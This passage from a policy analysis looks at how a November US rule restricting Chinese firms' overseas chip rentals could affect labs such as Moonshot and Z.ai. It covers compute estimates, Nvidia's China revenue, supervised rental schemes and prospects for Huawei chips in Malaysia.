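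The case of another Chinese lab, Z.ai, shows how hard it will be to isolate the rule's effect. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. The Business Times reports that it is late partly because American companies have made it harder to train a model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. One source said the new US rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The November target was already slipping before the rule, so the rule cannot have caused Z.ai to miss it, but it may lengthen the delay.

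Z.ai has also switched on part of a data center that uses Chinese chips. If the source is right, even a lab with its own Chinese hardware still needs foreign computing.

### How far would the chips in China go?

China's stock of chips at home is much larger than what its companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress estimates that about 24% of Chinese computing power will be abroad at the end of 2026. Suppose that all of it disappeared and that every company lost the same share. A job that depended only on computing would take longer by this factor:

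1 ÷ (1 − 0.24) ≈ 1.32

Cutting off foreign hosting would stretch six months to about eight for the average Chinese company. That delay is much smaller than the one Moonshot fears, and a company could reduce it by moving chips from serving users to training.

But not every chip in China is available or suitable for training. Many are the slower H20s, and companies already use many of the others to answer users' questions. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling had added the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to the stock by the end of 2025, but a lab can't easily combine small lots held by different owners into one cluster.

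The cutoff should also matter more over time, because it would stop Chinese companies from adding capacity abroad. In September 2026, Everlyn and colleagues expected the big Chinese cloud companies to double the data-center capacity they lease abroad to about 4 gigawatts by 2029. At 2.1 kilowatts per chip, the additional 2 gigawatts would power about 950,000 chips.

Optimists about Huawei point out that China can make plenty of processors. SemiAnalysis, which sells research to the chip industry, estimated that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced silicon wafers a month in 2026, and that 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend processors. This doesn't contradict Epoch AI's forecast, because without enough memory Huawei could make millions of processors and still be unable to sell most of them.

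### Can better methods replace chips?

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the best evidence that Chinese companies can build competitive models with limited computing. It came close to the leading American systems when it appeared in July 2026, although Moonshot had comparatively little computing, according to Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*. In November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

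K3 is less convincing as evidence about a cutoff, because Moonshot had rented chips abroad to train its models. Critics also allege that Moonshot used export-controlled Nvidia hardware and copied from American models. In September Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot, and OpenAI accused users connected with Moonshot of trying to extract the reasoning of OpenAI's models. Both companies compete with Moonshot and gain from tighter controls. But a source familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had slowed its work, which suggests that distillation had helped. Constantin reports that Moonshot has since turned to Google's and Meta's models.

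Efficient methods don't remove the need for chips either. American labs can adopt them too, and a lab that can train a model with half the computing usually wants to train a bigger one. K3's release revived doubts about Silicon Valley's expensive strategy, but analysts still expected demand for computing to keep rising, according to Liu (2026) in *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?*.

A stronger version of the argument is that the controls themselves push China to improve. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that the fear of losing Nvidia chips led Chinese labs to build better open models and adapt them to Chinese hardware. Hugging Face distributes open models, many of them Chinese, so it benefits from their success. The paper is right that the controls changed incentives, and Moonshot's approach to Chinese chipmakers fits the pattern. But more orders won't help Huawei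 much until it can get more memory.

### What can Chinese companies still rent?

The rule exempts some rentals, including recommender systems and installations below its threshold. ByteDance probably can't gain much by using this exemption to move recommendation work abroad and free chips at home for training. It already has good reasons to run TikTok's recommendations outside China, and Chinese data law makes it difficult to move its Chinese users' feeds abroad.

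Small rentals below the threshold are useful for running models but far too slow for training a leading one, and they may also be hard to get. According to a CNBC report cited in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), sellers of Nvidia chips have told neoclouds that they will supply nothing if any capacity goes to Chinese firms. This is much stricter than the rule, but it is safer for sellers, who can't easily tell whether a neocloud has rented 280 chips to Chinese customers or 3,000.

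Moonshot is trying to rent more computing capacity in Europe. Renting there avoids the new license requirement for shipments to Malaysia, but the requirement about Chinese customers still applies. A large European cluster would help Moonshot only if BIS approved it or the neocloud ignored the rule.

Renting inside the United States may be a bigger gap. BIS controls exports, and Tan explains that selling chips to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) said on 4 December that Chinese companies could still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. If ByteDance lost its cluster in Johor, it could therefore look for one in Texas. Tan suspects that Chinese companies have preferred other countries because US agencies can collect intelligence more easily at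 home. A company that couldn't rent elsewhere might accept that risk, at least until Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act.

### Would lost sales weaken Nvidia?

Nvidia and its defenders argue that foreign sales pay for the next generation of American chips. Nvidia reported $12.4 billion of revenue from China in the six months through July 2026, about 7% of its total, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Culper Research puts the share at more than 20% in the previous financial year by including customers outside China that serve Chinese companies. Culper is a short seller and profits if Nvidia's shares fall, so it has an interest in making Nvidia's dependence on Chinese demand look large.

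Even 20% would be a real loss only if nobody else wanted the chips. The Business Times reports that renting a B300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October and later fell 7%, to $7.19. At that price a chip that never sits idle still earns about $63,000 a year:

$7.19 × 8,760 hours ≈ $63,000

That nearly equals the hardware cost per chip in the ByteDance plan. Long leases are much cheaper, but a price this high suggests Nvidia can find other customers.

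The neoclouds and server makers have more to lose. Nanos and colleagues write that Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers in Southeast Asia that they can't ship servers already on order, and that some data-center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of their article, puts the AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule at $12.58 billion. This is decent evidence that supply is tightening, but the figure doesn't measure how much computing Chinese labs have lost, because a delayed contract may still go ahead.

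China could also retaliate. In 2025, it imposed sweeping controls on rare earth exports, partly in response to US tariffs and partly because BIS had extended its restrictions to the subsidiaries of listed companies. Tan notes that China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which the US defense industry needs. A magnet shortage could hurt the United States more than losing a few chip sales would.

### The case for supervised rental

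The United States could let Chinese companies rent chips abroad under supervision instead of cutting them off. A neocloud would identify its customers, record how many chips each one used and for how long, and report unusually large jobs. It could also lock out a customer that broke the terms, which isn't possible when a company runs smuggled servers in China.

Nvidia and the neoclouds favor letting Chinese companies rent chips and would earn money from it. Parekh, who writes a newsletter about the AI industry, also defends the practice, arguing that two US administrations deliberately left it legal and that it keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. ChinaTalk wants customer checks because it thinks the US government can't judge its own policy without knowing how Chinese companies use rented chips, even if the government never stops them.

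Supervision might also give the US government intelligence. Cloud companies generally say they don't inspect what their customers run, but they have the technical means to, and US surveillance law allows the government to collect information about foreigners abroad from American providers. This argument is stronger for American companies like Microsoft and Oracle than for Aolani, which is based in Singapore. It would support moving Chinese customers to American-owned data centers, although those are probably the ones they least want to use.

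Suppliers can already set conditions. According to Parekh, Nvidia has capped its cloud partners' Chinese business at levels ranging from 30% to 49% and has asked them to push out Chinese managers and investors. But these conditions concern who the customers are, and supervised rental would also need someone to check what the customers do.

Critics of supervised chip rental argue that switching off the chips after training achieves nothing, because the trained model can leave the country even if the chips stay. This is the strongest objection to supervised rental, especially since labs like Moonshot and Z.ai publish many of their models for anyone to download.

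Supervisors would therefore have to act during the training run. If a run takes only 16 days, a supervisor who reviews usage once a month might learn of it after the customer has moved the model elsewhere. A workable scheme would need automatic alerts and a limit on each customer's total computing use. Customers could still split or disguise their rentals, and Tan notes that BIS already struggles to enforce its hardware controls.

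The objection is weaker for running models than for training them. A company that takes its model home still needs chips there to serve its users, and it loses access to the foreign chips if the neocloud cuts it off. The case for supervision is therefore strongest for chatbots and video tools with foreign customers, and weakest for training a new flagship model.

Under the November rule's case-by-case review, officials could license inference with reporting conditions and refuse large training runs. They could also relax or tighten the terms later. That flexibility would partly address the worry, described by Tan, that Washington can use a cutoff as leverage only once. But Moonshot is already looking for Chinese suppliers, and it may keep them even if BIS later approves its rentals.

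### Would Malaysian data centers switch to Huawei?

Opponents of the cutoff also fear that it will drive data centers in countries like Malaysia to use Chinese hardware. Malaysia briefly seemed ready to try such hardware in May 2025. On 19 May, Deputy Communications Minister Teo Nie Ching announced that the country would run AI servers with Huawei's Ascend chips on a national scale, with 3,000 units in place by 2026. A day later, Bloomberg reported that Teo's office had withdrawn the remarks about Huawei without explanation. Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia.

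US pressure is the obvious explanation for the retraction, but the main evidence for it is that BIS had warned companies about using Ascend chips only six days before the announcement. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited the announcement as a reason to let American companies sell more freely, while supporters of tighter controls drew the opposite lesson.

The project was small in any case. If a unit meant one Ascend 910C, the 3,000 units would equal about 2,250 H100s, or 2.5% of the computing power in the ByteDance plan. If a unit meant a server with eight chips, they would equal about 18,000 H100s, or 20%.

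Malaysian data centers are unlikely to switch to Huawei chips on a large scale in the next few years. Huawei can't make enough chips for China, so it has few to export, and a Malaysian operator that installed them could face penalties from BIS. Chinese tenants would also have little reason to come, because they can use Huawei's chips at home. The Business Times reports that Asian data centers that lose Chinese customers are approaching American ones instead. Huawei would have a better chance with Malaysian companies and government agencies that want modest amounts of computing without needing US permission.
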